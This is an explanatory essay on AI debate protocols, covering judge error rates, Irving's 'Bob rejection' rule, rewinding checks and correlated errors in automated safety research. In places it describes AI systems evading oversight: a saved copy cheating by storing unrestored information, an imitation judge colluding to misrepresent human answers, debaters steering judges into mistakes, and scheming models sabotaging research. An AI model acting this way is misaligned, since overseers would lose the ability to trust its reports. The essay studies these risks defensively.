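As in the later debate theorems, the judge is a black-box oracle, which Irving calls *H*. A large computation, *M*, queries *H*. For example, *M* might follow every path in an argument tree, query *H* on the leaf question at the end of each, and combine the answers into a verdict, written *M*(*H*). *M* is too large to run in full, so debate serves as a shortcut to the same verdict.

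In an online comment, Irving asks separately whether the full computation would give a safe answer, even after small changes, and whether debate training leads to such an answer. Systematic bias can make even the full computation unsafe.

To get around a systematic error, *M* has to ask *H* a different question, such as what 7 × 13 is, but designers usually won't know which mistakes to plan for. Irving therefore starts from a weaker computation that would be safe if *H* made no mistakes or only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. He then looks for rules that make up for this weakness, provided people's mistakes are rare. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which gives each question's probability, but he doesn't assume anything about which questions *H* gets wrong. If developers do know where people go wrong, he hopes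 they can deal with those errors by other means.

In the prime-counting example, μ could give each number from 1 to 100 the same probability. If ε is 1%, the judge may be wrong about one number, and nobody knows which one.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Under the rule Irving calls "Bob rejection", Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob first chooses which questions to reject, up to an ε-fraction of them as measured by μ. If the debate reaches one of these questions, he can replace the judge's answer with his own.

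Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, and Alice claims there are at least 26 primes up to 100. Bob rejects the question about 91. They narrow the dispute as before, and Alice has to count at least one non-prime number to reach 26. The judge would have let her count 91, but Bob now answers that it isn't prime, so she loses.

Bob can use this power dishonestly. Even with a judge who makes no mistakes, he could reject the question about 97, declare that 97 isn't prime, and defeat the true claim that there are at least 25 primes. The claim that there are at least 24 would survive, because Alice can leave out 97 and still count 24.

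| What the judge believes | Highest claim Alice can defend under ordinary rules | Highest claim she can defend if Bob has one overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| 91 is prime | At least 26 (false) | At least 25 |
| No mistakes | At least 25 | At least 24 |
| 97 is not prime | At least 24 | At least 23 |

Every claim in the last column is true, so the rule worked. But it often prevents Alice from establishing the whole truth, and she falls furthest short when the judge's own mistake also counts against her. Bob could also make a non-prime count as a prime. With the judge who makes no mistakes, Alice could use two debates to show at most that there are between 24 and 26 primes. She couldn't show that the number is odd, because changing a single answer makes it even.

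Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

Bob has to choose his overwrites before Alice divides up her count. If he could wait, he would need only one overwrite to defeat any claim that there are primes at all. For example, if Alice claimed only that there is at least one prime up to 100, she would have to say which half of the range it is in, then which half of that half, until she named a number such as 2. Bob would then overrule the judge about 2 and win.

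### Which questions count

The rule limits Bob to a fraction of the questions, but Irving points out that this fraction depends on whether the distribution is of questions people normally face or of leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. These distributions may be very different, because debaters learn to steer towards questions that people get wrong. The judge who is wrong only about 91, among the numbers up to a million, makes a mistake one time in a million if every number is equally likely, but every time if Alice leads each debate to 91.

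Debate can therefore be unsafe even when people answer everyday questions accurately. Developers can always find out which leaf questions come up by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of everyday questions. Whichever distribution they use, they still have to assume that people's errors stay below ε.

Both choices have drawbacks. If developers let Bob reject 1% of questions as measured by how often they come up in debates, he can't reject the question about 91 when most debates end there, and Alice's lie wins. If they measure by everyday questions, he can easily reject the one about 91, but he can also reject whole subjects. Questions about category theory probably make up far less than 1% of what people are normally asked, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them. Alice would then lose every debate that depended on the judge's answers about category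 theory, even if her claim was true and her argument was perfect.

### A saved copy of Bob

In the prime-counting example, Bob can announce his choice by saying "91", but for questions in ordinary language, the list of everything he would reject could be far too long to write down. Irving adapts cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice. The adapted version uses an earlier copy of Bob, named Cliff.

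1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob in his current state. This is Cliff.
3. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff whether he would reject each one, restoring him to the saved state every time. This shows whether he rejects too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob can set the answer.

Cliff doesn't remember earlier questions, so his replies amount to a fixed list. He can't decide to reject 97 after seeing that Alice relies on it. If the limit is 1% and the developers try 1,000 questions, Cliff should reject at most about 10. If he would reject 3% of all questions, he will reject about 30 of the 1,000, which the developers will notice. Alice and Bob both continue from the point at which the developers saved Cliff, so Irving expects them to know what he will reject. Alice can then build an argument that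 avoids those questions.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use saved copies similarly in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to stop an AI system from adjusting an answer to fit earlier questions. They warn that their guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that isn't restored along with it, and Cliff could cheat in the same way.

Cliff also has to work out in advance which of the judge's mistakes might matter, perhaps across a large part of the argument tree. Irving considered letting Cliff choose gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but didn't know how to do it. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the developers can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections. Debaters with limited computing power can also reject only sets of questions they can describe efficiently, and the judge's mistakes may not form such a set. Irving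 thinks the rule would still achieve something with realistic debaters, but he isn't confident.

### How many errors to allow for

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone would choose ε. Measuring people's error rate requires correct answers to compare theirs with, and there are none for many of the questions that matter.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts who take longer. Comparing these answers with an ordinary judge's would give developers some idea of ε if they also know μ, which he admits is hard to know. The comparison would miss any mistake that the experts share with the judge, a problem that also arises when choosing judges.

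His other suggestion was to set ε by what is useful instead of what is safe. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. For example, someone who only needs to know whether there are at least 20 primes up to 100 can give Bob five overwrites, but not six. This shows how many errors the task can tolerate, but not whether the judge makes more than that. Irving himself says the option "isn't amazing".

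The error rate could also be too high for the rule to work. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were wrong about 37% of the claims before the debates. With 37 overwrites, Bob could strike out all 25 primes up to 100. The rule is useful only if leaf questions are much easier than contested claims about a pandemic, as they should be.

Dai also asked what kinds of questions have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the oracle can answer whether any computer program eventually stops, which no general method can determine. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ gives all programs the same probability. Unless Alice can prove the answer herself, she has to rely on the oracle's answers about this program and related ones. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer she needs. The category-theory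 example has the same difficulty. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to human judges, and Irving's reply doesn't address it.

The analogy assumes that Bob chooses his overwrites after seeing the question, as he does in the procedure with Cliff. If he had to choose them before seeing it, a dishonest Bob couldn't target Alice's argument so easily. But an honest Bob would need to know the judge's mistakes on every subject that might come up.

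Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε measured with calm volunteers might therefore be too low for judges facing a debater trained to mislead them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method in which a person checks a single AI system's claims. It uses two error rates instead of one: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. This separates flaws in the check from mistakes by the person, but users must supply both rates, so Dai's question about measurement applies here too.

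### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl, Irving and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has learned through debate to be honest. One of its main assumptions, "good human input", is that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.

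Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic error. Because a model imitating people would do the judging, the limit applies both to how far people's judgments are from the truth and to how far the model's judgments are from people's.

Trial debates could provide evidence about how well judges perform. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with the right answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions nobody can check. For those questions, researchers could see whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, though this would miss undiscovered biases. Buhl and colleagues also list the maximum acceptable error rate as an open problem.

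Their main worry about the imitation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They think tests could show that the model can't deceive its developers this way, since it doesn't need to be more capable than a person.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Questions about AI research may provoke less moral and emotional bias than other subjects, but people will still make reasoning errors. One possible improvement they mention is letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong, which is close to what Bob does when he rejects a question.

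The safety case also requires the full computation to be stable, so that small changes in its inputs don't change the outcome. This matters because training will only approximate that computation. Stability would also give some protection against a judge who is slightly wrong.

### Arguments with a margin

In the more recent theoretical paper *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to an ε-fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much.

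They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. A majority vote won't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

Chen and colleagues measure ε as a share of the questions that come up in the computation, so they don't have to choose an everyday distribution. But the judge then has to be right about nearly all of those questions, which is doubtful if most of them concern a subject the judge misunderstands. In their method, everyone also knows the computation in advance, whereas in an ordinary debate Alice decides how to divide her claim and can choose a division that relies on the judge's mistakes.

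Chen and colleagues' method needs no opponent when the computation is robust. A single AI system supplies the answers that the oracle would supposedly give, and a checker compares a random sample of them with the oracle's real answers. The output can be wrong only if more than an ε-fraction of the supplied answers are false. If ε is 1% and the output is wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one false answer about 95% of the time, however many answers the computation uses. Sampling isn't enough when the output depends on every answer, as it does when computing whether a count is odd or even, because the checker then has to verify them all.

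Guan and colleagues tested a more efficient version with an oracle based on the judge from the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Their computations made between 256 and about 67 million queries to this oracle, while the checker needed a median of about 76 queries. These checks catch a system that misrepresents what the judge would say. They can't catch the judge's own mistakes because they use the judge's answers as the standard of comparison, so only the margin in the computation protects against those mistakes.

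*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar requirement to debate. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob can either dispute one of them or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Alice loses if the sensitivity objection is justified.

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 qualify. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which, he has about a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking at random. But if Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, one false claim is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and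 colleagues think people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments but fails if one of them is wrong.

When the smaller claims need dividing again, Bob has to pick a false one at each level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the lie, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose it. Checking everything could take 99³ questions, or nearly a million.

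The proof assumes the judge answers the leaf questions correctly, but the margin also allows for some mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 of the 17 false claims, Bob's chance in a one-level debate falls from 26% to 18%, and he can make up for this with more debates. If the judge accepts all 17, perhaps because those papers use a method the judge wrongly trusts, Bob can't win.

Under Irving's rule, Bob would need 17 overwrites to be safe from a mistake of that size. Alice could then defend only assumptions that at least 67 of the 99 papers support, because she needs 50 left after losing 17. A justified assumption that 60 papers support would fail.

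Li and colleagues also prove that their rules are close to the best possible for a protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. To do much better, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgments are structured. An obvious thing to study would be which mistakes tend to occur together.

### Mistakes that occur together

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in plans to have AI agents do safety research. The agents would produce evidence about whether a more capable successor is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the successor isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, the risk may be much higher than it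 looks, even though no single paper misstates its evidence.

For example, suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and each of ten papers doubles the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming reach 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose the papers share an assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

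Papers can share errors because the agents had the same training, human reviewers have the same biases, or a whole field uses the same methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may link errors across a group of papers even if no two papers' errors are correlated. For example, if you toss two fair coins, seeing one doesn't change the odds that they match, but once you see both, you know whether they do.

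Debate usually breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the judge's answers are simple to combine. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols can't do this properly when the uncertainties are correlated. Following a single path through the argument makes the problem worse, because a judge who examines one paper may not learn that nine others rely on the same assumption. Bob could point this out if he noticed it, but if he is a copy of the model that wrote the papers, he may take the assumption for granted too.

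Leaf questions may not always be easy for the judge to answer. For example, one step in an assessment might be to decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another, and experts could disagree about that. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge each part better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

Correlated mistakes also affect the limit on errors in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues want to show that a system makes too few bad decisions to sabotage a research project, even if each one does as much harm as possible. Suppose a project has 1,000 decisions, sabotage takes 50 bad ones, and the system gets 1% wrong on average. If it makes about 10 mistakes in every project, sabotage is very unlikely. But if one project in 20 depends on a misconception that makes 20% of its decisions wrong, and the other projects have no errors,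 the average is still 1% and that one project has about 200 bad decisions.

An agent could reduce the problem by choosing a few key papers for people to examine closely, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new protocols on problems that only experts can judge and whose evidence is correlated in complicated ways. The experts' answers would show how much each protocol helps non-experts.
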